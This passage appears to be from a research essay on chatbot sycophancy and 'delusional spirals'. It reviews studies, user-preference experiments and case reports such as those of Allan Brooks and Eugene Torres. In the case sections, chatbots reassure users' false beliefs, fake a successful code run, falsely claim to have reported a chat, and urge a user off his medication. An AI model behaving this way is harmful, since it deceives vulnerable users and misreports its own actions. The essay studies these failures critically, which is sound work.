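Sharma and colleagues also measured four "amplifying factors", features of a conversation that might make distortion more likely. By Anthropic's count, about 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, in the narrow sense of visible distress such as an acute crisis. Severe emotional attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and severe "authority projection", in which a user might treat Claude as a master or a god, in 1 in 3,900. The more severe a factor was, the more often the conversation had the potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Attachment and authority projection were most strongly linked to signs that this distortion had actually happened.

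Some of these links may be artificial, because the same model rated both the factors and the distortion from the same transcript. A user who tells Claude "you know better than me" is also giving the classifier evidence that Claude is replacing the user's judgment. But if the links are real, they weaken the case for opt-in protection, because a person who regards a chatbot as a soulmate or a master is unlikely to want it to be more critical.

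Risk also depends on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. A user's risk can therefore change within an hour, for example if a programmer who has used Claude safely all day then asks it whether his wife is manipulating him.

User ratings are a more direct clue to whether people notice. Sharma and colleagues applied their classifiers to more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it. But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted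 false beliefs.

Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. Regret was one of the signs used to identify actions against a user's values, while the signs of a false belief included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". People who rate conversations are also self-selected, and someone who realises the truth a month later is unlikely to change their rating. Still, the result is unsurprising, since people who hold a false belief think it is true. These users were satisfied with their conversations just when a critical mode might have helped them.

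### Insight

In psychiatry, insight is a person's awareness that their own beliefs or experiences may be symptoms of illness. Clinicians usually divide it into parts. *Role of Clinical Insight at First Month in Predicting Relapse* lists being aware of having a disorder, understanding its social consequences, recognizing particular symptoms as symptoms, and accepting the need for treatment. A patient can have one without the others. He may agree that he is ill, for example, but insist that the voices he hears are real.

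Researchers often measure insight with an interview, the Scale to Assess Unawareness of Mental Disorder. *Insight in Individuals With First-episode Psychosis* used it to score 90 people's insight into having a disorder, its social consequences and the effects of medication. In the acute phase, people with poorer insight had more severe positive symptoms, such as delusions and hallucinations. Other researchers use clinical records. For *Recorded poor insight as a predictor of service use outcomes*, Ramu, Kolliakou and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that searched the notes of 2,026 first-episode patients in London for statements that the patient had poor insight.

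Poor insight is common, although estimates depend heavily on the measure. In *The right occipital lobe and poor insight in first-episode psychosis*, 68 of 108 patients (63%) had poor insight. *Insight and Associated Factors among Patients with Schizophrenia in Mental Specialized Hospital* cites estimates of 50% to 80% for schizophrenia, and an international pilot study by the World Health Organization that put the figure at 98%.

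These figures may understate the problem among people who have not yet seen a doctor. An interviewer can score insight only in someone a clinician has already judged to be ill, and poor insight may itself delay treatment. The people least aware of their illness are therefore probably underrepresented in the clinics where researchers recruit.

Someone with poor insight may still choose a critical mode for some other reason. A man who believes that his neighbours are spying on him may know that chatbots flatter people, and may dislike it. But when the chatbot agrees with him about the neighbours, he has no reason to see that as flattery, because he thinks it is correct.

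Insight also changes over time. It is often severely impaired during a first episode, improves for most people in the months after diagnosis, and may then decline again. The months of recovery are probably the best time for a patient to choose a critical mode, ideally with a clinician's help. If insight declines later, the patient can switch the mode off with a click.

### Thinking that other people are easier to influence

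People without any illness also misjudge their own susceptibility. One form of this is the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias or a persuasive message affects others but doubt that it affects them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) connects this effect with a finding from preventive health that people act on a risk only when they feel susceptible to it. On this view, a user could believe what they read about spirals and still think that only other people need to turn on a critical mode.

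Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for their results but did not test it, so the evidence that it applies to chatbots is indirect. Other research supports it, though. According to *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), users typically underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are. In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier describes a Stanford study in which participants could not tell sycophantic replies from objective ones and found both equally neutral. The wording of the replies helps explain why. When one user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model replied that his actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

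According to Fortune (2026), Dan Jurafsky, one of the leaders of the Stanford research, holds that sycophantic replies still affect people who recognise that a model is sycophantic. He said users don't realise that sycophancy makes them more self-centred and "more morally dogmatic". This account is compatible with the previous one, though the two sound opposed. A user can know that chatbots flatter people in general without spotting it in a particular reply, or can spot it and still underestimate its effect.

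Flattery may also make this worse. Steve Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots strengthen people's belief that they are better than average (PsyPost, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*). If that belief extends to their own judgment, which seems likely, people who have spent months with a flattering chatbot will feel less need for a critical one than they did at the start.

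Most users never enter a spiral, so many people who think they are safe are right. But people at high risk may feel just as safe as everyone else. If opting in to a critical mode depends on how safe people feel, and that feeling is unrelated to their risk, people at high risk will opt in about as often as others. They will opt in less often if they feel safer than others, and poor insight and heavy exposure to flattery are both reasons to expect that.

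### Who could know

People with a known severe mental illness have the best chance of learning that they are at risk, because a clinician can tell them. Østergaard urges caution with chatbots for anyone with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Dohnány and colleagues point to two plausible reasons for their higher risk: people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence, and people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often lonely, which makes long conversations with a chatbot more likely. An opt-in critical mode could become part of these patients' treatment plans if they have enough insight to agree to it and keep it on.

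People with an unrecognised risk get weaker warnings. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whose only psychiatric history before his first episode was social anxiety, treated by a school counsellor. His evenings alone with a chatbot came after his diagnosis. PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* describes a 26-year-old woman who had depression, anxiety, ADHD and a family history of mental health problems, but no earlier psychosis. She worked in medicine and understood how AI worked. Histories like these are far too common to predict psychosis in any one person, and a warning to everyone who has ever been anxious would mostly reach people who will never have an episode.

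Age is an equally imprecise predictor of risk. Psychosis most often begins between 18 and 21, according to the University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis*, which also cites a finding that 22% of Americans in that age group use generative AI for mental health advice.

Some people who spiral have no known risk factor. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 of their 28 cases. But psychiatric records are a poor place to look for such people, because they may never see a psychiatrist. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards strange convictions over days or weeks, and others who report a "spiritual awakening" that can be profound and destabilising without anyone recognising it as mental illness. Experiments with ordinary users haven't found the effects of flattery concentrated in the groups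 they tested, so these people may have no trait from which they could tell they are at risk. Each of them may face only a tiny risk, but there are so many of them that they could still account for many of the spirals.

### Cause or coincidence

It is not yet clear whether chatbots cause psychotic episodes, worsen them or merely accompany them. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that existing evidence cannot show either of the first two, and notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is a description, not a diagnosis.

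Some cases must be coincidences. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, many of them at the age when psychosis usually begins, so some would have a first episode while using one even if chatbots were harmless. The illness could also lead to the chatbot use, because a person who is becoming ill may withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot instead. Other triggers are often present too. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose episode it attributes to a drug, although the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

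The idea that chatbots worsen episodes has more support. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and hallucinations, though it calls this mechanism provisional. Dohnány and colleagues tested a similar idea by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a paranoid user and another play the chatbot. Over 300 simulated conversations, each side's paranoia increased the other's. This shows how a model can behave, but it is weak evidence about patients because a model played the user.

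The Vanderbilt raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases. But they worked from clinicians' notes, so their ratings depended on what the clinicians believed about the cause. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, but chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of the problem were also growing over that period.

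Chat logs could show whether delusional ideas appeared before or after heavy chatbot use. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The order matters because a critical mode can't prevent psychotic episodes that chatbots only accompany. If chatbots instead amplify beliefs that are still forming, the mode would have to be on before the user had any reason to think it necessary.

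## What happens when users in a spiral ask for a reality check

Some users become suspicious in the middle of a spiral and ask for criticism even though no setting prompts them to. In the best-documented cases, they asked the same chatbot that had helped build the belief. It usually reassured them, which gave them another reason to believe. One man got an accurate answer only when he described his theory to a different chatbot, which had no access to the earlier conversation.

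### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical theory. He was 47 and had no history of mental illness. Brooks wrote 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He later gave the transcript to the New York Times, whose analysis appears in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

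Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT began on 6 May, when he asked it to explain pi after watching a video with his eight-year-old son. He said that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, saw this as the point where the replies turned from mostly accurate to flattering. OpenAI had finished withdrawing its flattering April update a week before the conversation began, so the version it restored was still sycophantic enough to sustain a spiral.

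Brooks didn't know that chatbots tend to flatter people, but he had doubts from the first night. Eight hours after the question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy". Brooks had not finished high school, and ChatGPT listed people without degrees who had done great things, including Leonardo da Vinci.

He went on to ask for a reality check more than 50 times, about once in every hundred exchanges, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. A review of similar cases by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues quotes one of these questions, "You're not just hyping me up, right", which is very close to asking whether the chatbot was being sycophantic.

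Brooks also asked for proof, which should have been a better test than asking for an opinion. ChatGPT, which he had by then named Lawrence, wrote programs meant to break industry-standard encryption. The early ones were real, but when they made little progress, ChatGPT faked a success, and Brooks lacked the expertise to notice. The mathematician Terence Tao told the Times that a language model asked for code to verify something will often just cheat.

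ChatGPT also interpreted outside evidence for Brooks. On its advice, he warned security professionals and government agencies that encryption was at risk. Only a mathematician at a US federal agency replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious, and later that at least one security agency was probably watching him. It also told him several times that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. Nolan (2025), drawing on an analysis by former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, reported in Fortune's Chinese edition that this was false.

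Brooks's friends weren't much help either. He sent screenshots to Louis, his best friend of 20 years, who replied "You might be onto something!" and came to believe the theory too. Louis saw that Brooks was unhealthily absorbed in the conversation, but the promised riches made this seem reasonable.

The experts' silence finally made Brooks look elsewhere. He asked ChatGPT once more whether the theory might have been a hallucination, and it answered, "The work is sound." He then described the theory to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks took this back to ChatGPT, which admitted after a long argument that the theory was false.

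A Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant, but his own therapist did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks gave up the belief soon after he got a credible reason to, which fits the therapist's view better.

Brooks's case doesn't fit well with the idea that people in a spiral don't want criticism. He noticed a risk, repeatedly asked for an honest opinion, and might well have switched on a critical mode if someone had shown him one. He didn't get useful criticism because he asked the wrong source.

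### Eugene Torres

ChatGPT dismissed Brooks's suspicions until the end, but it agreed with Eugene Torres's, and this did not help him. Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), another New York Times reprint, reports that in May 2025 he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that we live in a computer-generated world. He had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality. He thought of ChatGPT as a powerful search engine and, like Brooks, did not know that it tended to be sycophantic.

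ChatGPT told Torres that he was one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake them from within. eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* reports that when he asked whether he could fly if he thought about it hard enough, ChatGPT said yes. It also encouraged him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine, and cut off his friends and family. *Spiraling with ChatGPT* (Ha, 2025) reports that he did all of this.

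Torres eventually became suspicious and confronted ChatGPT, which replied, "I lied. I manipulated. I wrapped control in poetry." It also claimed to have done the same to 12 other people, which it almost certainly invented, since it had no way of knowing what had happened to them. A sycophantic chatbot will agree with an accusation as readily as with a theory, so when Torres accused ChatGPT, it gave him a confession as dramatic as its earlier story.

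The confession didn't end the episode. ChatGPT now directed Torres to the press, and exposing what it had done became his new mission. Other users had similar experiences, judging by the headline of Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Tells Users to Alert the Media*. Torres had noticed that something was wrong and said so, but he was still using ChatGPT when the Times published his story that June.

The technology writer John Gruber (2025) objected to how the Times told this story. He accepted that ChatGPT's answers had fed Torres's paranoia and delusions, but saw "zero evidence" that they had caused them. He is right that one man's transcript can't settle the cause. But whether or not ChatGPT started the delusions, challenging it did not get Torres out of the spiral.

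### A patient who understood the technology

Doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, knew more about their patient than journalists knew about Torres. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes the 26-year-old medical worker mentioned earlier, who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had worked with language models, but never with chatbots.

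She first used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, after 36 hours without sleep while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to find out whether he had left behind an AI version of himself. During a second sleepless night she gave ChatGPT more details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a list of his "digital footprints" and told her tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy." A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised.

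The warnings were roughly what a critical mode should produce. She kept going despite them, and the replies became more affirming as the night went on. A single critical reply has little effect if the user can continue until they get a more agreeable one.

Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant she took for ADHD. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred, and told it to act as a therapist. It now ran GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she had another stretch of poor sleep and again believed she was in contact with her brother. She also believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She needed another three days in hospital.

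Pierre and colleagues write that the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. A less compliant model did not prevent the relapse, which is evidence that no critical mode would help much in cases like hers. Lack of sleep, the stimulant, a mood disorder and a longstanding tendency to magical thinking may all have contributed. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who did not treat her, told Live Science that the chatbot probably wasn't the only cause.

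After the second episode she decided to use ChatGPT only for work. This user-side remedy was perhaps a good one, but she adopted it only after two hospital stays.

### What 19 users' chat logs contain

Journalists and doctors tend to write up striking cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, covers a larger but still unusual set of conversations. It analysed the chats of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, one of whom had died by suicide. The logs came through a survey and the Human Line Project, a support group, and held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

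The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes, which they narrowed to 28. A code is a label for something a user or chatbot does in a single message, such as expressing isolation or claiming to be sentient. A Gemini model then read each message, along with the three before it, and scored how well each code fit from 0 to 10. A message received a code if the score was at least 7, or at least 9 for codes about self-harm and violence and a few other codes.

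To validate the labels, seven of the researchers rated 560 messages, with three raters for each message. Each code had 20 messages, ten that the model had flagged and ten chosen at random. Agreement between the model and the majority of raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.566, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A related measure of agreement among the raters was 0.613. Both are moderate to fairly good for such subjective judgments.

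The model missed only 8 of the 191 instances that the raters found, but the raters rejected 116 of the 299 labels it applied. The study's counts are therefore probably too high.

Moore and colleagues report markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages, although a caption in the same paper puts the share at more than 70%. The 70% figure is an average across users. The 80% figure may come from pooling all the messages, which would give a large influence to the heaviest user, who accounts for almost a third of them.

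The definition of sycophancy is also broad. It even includes summarising what the user has just said, which any good listener does. The most common marker, praise or encouragement, appeared in 65% of chatbot messages for the average user, and the raters confirmed 15 of the 18 such labels in their sample. Attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas appeared in 37.5% of messages, but the raters confirmed only 4 of 13 such labels.

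A reality check depends most on how chatbots handle counter-evidence, but the data on this are the weakest. The model flagged 6,145 messages in which a chatbot dismissed or explained away evidence, and 16 of the 19 users had at least five such messages. But a majority of raters accepted none of the 20 messages sampled for this code as an example of it, so nobody has validated the count. In some messages that the model scored highly, the chatbot wasn't discussing any other evidence.

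The logs are more convincing. One user showed a chatbot articles, as well as accounts from people they knew, that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others wanted to suppress. Another chatbot told a user that a failed test "does not mean your idea is wrong". Jared Moore, who led the study, says in Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) that chatbots often dismiss counter-evidence, but these examples don't show how often.

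The study had no comparison group. The researchers chose people who had reported harm and left out logs that showed no signs of delusion, so they can't say whether chatbots flatter people more in spirals than in other long conversations, or whether the flattery caused the harm. Most of the participants had no diagnosis on record. Still, if praise is the chatbot's normal response, a user learns very little from a reassuring answer to "am I being foolish?"

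### Why the same chatbot is a poor judge

An answer is evidence for a belief only if the chatbot would probably have answered differently had the belief been false. To use invented numbers, suppose Brooks first gave his theory a one-in-a-million chance and assumed ChatGPT was twice as likely to reassure him if the theory was right as if it was wrong. Each reassurance would then double the odds, and after 20 he would think the theory about as likely to be right as wrong. But if ChatGPT would have reassured him either way, the odds should not have moved. Asking 50 times can therefore be worse than asking once, because each answer adds confidence without adding evidence. Users who know about sycophancy can discount the answers, although a formal model suggests that even perfectly rational ones may spiral.

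ChatGPT's admissions were no more reliable than its reassurances. It gave Brooks an accurate answer only after Gemini had done so and Brooks had pressed the point, and it gave Torres a false confession when he accused it of lying. In both cases, its answer shifted towards what the user already suspected.

The conversation's history also affects how a chatbot responds. Toner compares a chatbot to an improvising actor adding to a scene. After three weeks of text about a historic breakthrough, advice to get some sleep and talk to a friend is an unlikely next line. The New York Times tested this by giving excerpts from Brooks's conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both went along with the story much as ChatGPT had, wherever they entered the conversation, even though they saw fewer than 20 earlier messages.

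Gemini rejected the theory when Brooks described it from scratch but endorsed it when asked to continue his ChatGPT conversation, though the two tests may have used different versions of Gemini. The comparison isn't clean, because Brooks asked Gemini to judge the theory, while the later test asked for the next reply to whatever he had written to ChatGPT. In one of those messages, Brooks said that he was obsessed with the conversation and hadn't eaten that day. Both chatbots confirmed his breakthroughs and told him to eat.

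*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on a larger scale. The researchers took 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 people who had been through spirals, and had newer models reply at each of the user's turns. Every model gave fewer delusional replies than the original chatbots. GPT-5.4 gave them on 15.6% of turns, compared with 86.2% for the originals. Part of this improvement arises because the researchers picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again, its rate was only 50.3%.

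Longer histories made some behaviour worse. With 100 more messages of earlier conversation, the rate of delusional replies rose by about four percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. Sycophancy did not measurably change. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the shorter history and 41.1% with 350 more messages. These effects are real but too small to suggest that history alone determines the answer. Models have also improved since, so a user who asks the same questions today may well get a better answer than Brooks did.

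ChatGPT can draw on earlier chats, and in 2025 this memory was on by default. A user who opens a new chat to get a fresh opinion may still get an answer based on the old conversation, unless they have turned memory off.

In the logs that Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied, several people had rituals for preserving "their" chatbot from one session to the next, and some chatbots helped them. Attached users can hold on to a persona that validates them with the same customisation tools that cautious users use to ask for criticism. They may see a reply that breaks character as a fault to repair, or as harm to someone they love. Because some customisation strengthens spirals, its wider use doesn't show that users are better protected.

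Even people who understand that they are in a spiral may turn to the chatbot for help. For *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through a spiral. One said, "I tried to get it to help me analyze the spiral." According to the study's summary, *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, validation had sometimes turned the chatbot into an "intellectual authority" for participants. To users who trust the chatbot this much, asking it to check its own work can seem sensible.

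### What has broken a spiral

The Gemini answer is the best evidence that a user-side remedy can work. Brooks got it with one message, after more than 50 questions to ChatGPT had failed. Gemini had no earlier replies to stay consistent with, and it received the whole fantastic story at once instead of in small steps. Brooks was also ready to listen by then, because the experts' silence had already troubled him. The same answer might have had less effect in the first week, when ChatGPT was still promising him a fortune.

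Events can also provide a check. Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, is one of the ChatGPT users who describe their delusions in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. In April 2025, she went to the beach for a sunset date with another writer, called Aven, but nobody came. A belief that predicts a meeting at a particular time and place can fail in a way that everyone can see, unlike a theory about the nature of numbers. But a chatbot can explain away a failed prediction, as ChatGPT did when nobody answered Brooks's warnings.

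Other people don't always provide a dependable check. Louis joined in, and some of the people Yang and colleagues interviewed had rejected their families' concerns. In the case Shah and Morrin describe, the chatbot contradicted the patient's doctors. Many users in a spiral also have fewer people left to ask. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm from users and those close to them, and found social isolation in 57% and a relationship breakdown in 33%. The analysis couldn't establish how much of this came before the chatbot use.

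How spirals usually end is unknown. Only 8 of the 185 reports clearly described a recovery, while 30 described continuing symptoms and most included neither. The reports came from the Human Line Project, which also supplied some of the chat logs, and Brooks helped connect Moore, Anthis and colleagues with participants. Much of the evidence therefore comes from one community, whose members are unusually likely to have recognised what happened to them, because someone who still believes in their discovery has no reason to join a support group for people who were deceived.

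A second opinion is also less likely to help someone with a true delusion, since contradicting delusions often doesn't work, as *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) notes. Medication and rest seem to have helped the patient in San Francisco more than any argument could have.

For people like Brooks, who can still be talked out of a false belief, the cases favour checking the claim outside the original conversation over using the usual critical mode. A blunt preset or an instruction to "be critical" changes how the chatbot replies but leaves the history in place, so the user is still asking the system that built the belief. A button that sent only the user's claim to a model with no memory of them would come closer to what Gemini gave Brooks. The user would still have to press it, describe the claim fairly and accept an unwelcome answer. Brooks took three weeks to try something similar, and he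 had access to Gemini because his employer provided it.

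## Which style of chatbot people choose when they are given a choice

Allan Brooks kept asking ChatGPT for an honest opinion, but most experiments suggest that most people prefer an agreeable chatbot to one that challenges them. The default is already about as agreeable as they like. A sizeable minority choose criticism, and many users complain about flattery, but there is little evidence that these are the people at highest risk.

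### A choice between three chatbots

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation they needed advice on and discuss it with three chatbots, for three turns each. One chatbot supported the user's views, one stayed impartial, and one questioned the user's reasoning. All three ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone, and participants knew them only as Models A, B and C. Participants then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to.

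Most participants (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot. The test statistic in the paper implies that the challenging chatbot got either 25.0% or 20.4%, and the third chatbot got the other share. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective.

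The experiment tests only one of the five steps an opt-in protection depends on, wanting criticism. Participants didn't have to notice a risk or find a setting, and they had just tried the critical option, which few people browsing a settings menu have done. If 25% of users get past this step and 80% get past each of the other four, about 10% end up with a working protection. If only 20.4% get past this step, about 8% do.

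Real demand for critical chatbots could be higher. Everyone in the experiment was discussing a personal problem, and someone who wants sympathy about a break-up may still want criticism of a business plan. The people who didn't want flattery, 45.4% of the sample, were also divided between the neutral and challenging chatbots. Three turns is a short time to try a critical chatbot, though more time may not help. In a three-week study by the same researchers, people who used the sycophantic chatbot consistently found it more understanding and helpful than others found the neutral or challenging one.

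### Ratings of agreeable and critical answers

People also rate agreement more highly when they see only one kind of answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on disputes between people, with 2,405 participants. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds.

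After the live conversations, people in the sycophantic group rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, 25% above the other group. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where ratings of being in the right were 62% and 43% higher and willingness to make amends was 28% and 21% lower. Yet participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to return to it.

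These experiments compared agreement with disapproval and left out neutral replies because Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took them as mild approval. Some of the difference may therefore reflect a dislike of disapproval rather than a taste for flattery. But in the three-way choice, people also chose the sycophantic chatbot considerably more often than the neutral one.

In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies, which were either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. On this evidence, switching to a curt preset gives users no more protection if the chatbot still agrees with them.

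Prism Agenda, a Korean website, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026) in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one, or a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who got the challenging one felt they had learned more, and wrote longer answers that developed their thoughts further. The popular model's effects were close to those of the validating chatbot.

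In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. They wrote instructions for one objective persona and two sycophantic ones, and included a baseline with no instructions. The objective persona had to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. They first ran the personas through automatic tests, including one in which a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. They then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one persona.

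| Persona | Correct answers after repeated pressure | Replies that accepted the user's framing | Discussions that left the participant less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 20.3% | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 50.5% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 58.8% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 71.6% | 9.7% |

Participants gave the objective persona the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic persona, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. Participants also trusted it less than the baseline. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these ratings.

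The objective persona had few visible benefits to make up for this. Participants changed their opinions about equally often with each persona. The objective persona may have made people less sure of themselves, but the overall difference between personas narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The strongly sycophantic persona also lowered confidence fairly often. In a second study, 198 people used the personas for feedback on their emails. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but their final emails were no better. Someone who tries a critical mode on everyday tasks like these may find it less pleasant and see no benefit, and so have good reason to switch it off.

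Naveed and Fain point out that they can't separate the disagreement from the way the persona expressed it, so a more tactful critic might lose less approval. They also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their results don't show that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer. Respondents to an international survey they cite mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they wanted from AI. Such people might well choose Candid from a menu because they like the idea of it, then go back to the default after a week.

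### How much agreement people want

An experiment with 1,500 participants suggests that companies would not profit by supplying more and more agreement, even if people like it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each participant ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or had no chat before deciding.

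The ordinary chatbot was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. The gap was 59 points for the more sycophantic version. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and weaker evidence suggests they were also somewhat less willing to use it again.

Talking to the ordinary chatbot also moved people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted it would push them apart. Even the more sycophantic version didn't push them further apart than having no chat did. The researchers' explanation is that chatbots supply useful information along with the flattery, and that people who are used to the flattery discount it.

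These were short conversations about mostly unemotional choices, so they show little about what happens after 300 hours. But they do suggest that ordinary users aren't helpless. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than the default, but Naveed and Fain did. Across the two studies, approval falls when a chatbot is more critical than the default, and stays flat or falls when it is more flattering. Most users are therefore roughly content with the default and have little reason to open the settings.

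### Whether there is a distinct vulnerable group

Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study followed 1,364 people who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Some had no chatbot. The rest had 12 conversations about matters such as relationships and careers with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family. Their preference for friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than that of people with the neutral chatbot.

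The group with the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. They were probably comparing those interactions with the chatbot, which made them feel nearly as well understood as the people in their lives did. This feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the researchers wiped the chatbot's memory after each conversation.

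Some expected harms didn't appear. The sycophantic chatbot left people no more certain of their views than the neutral one did, and no more likely to rate themselves above the average person. The second result counts against the suggestion, based on Rathje's research, that prolonged flattery makes people feel less need for a critic. Three weeks may have been too short for these effects to appear.

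The researchers had also planned to check whether the chatbot affected some people more than others, but they did not find larger effects among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or higher prior trust in AI. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that their results held after controlling for demographics and personality, and they concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible.

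These studies don't show that everyone is equally likely to enter a spiral. They measured outcomes such as willingness to apologise and satisfaction with friends, and people who take paid online surveys probably include very few on the edge of a psychotic episode. The average effects in the three-week study were also small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and a study needs far more participants to show that an effect differs between groups than to show it exists.

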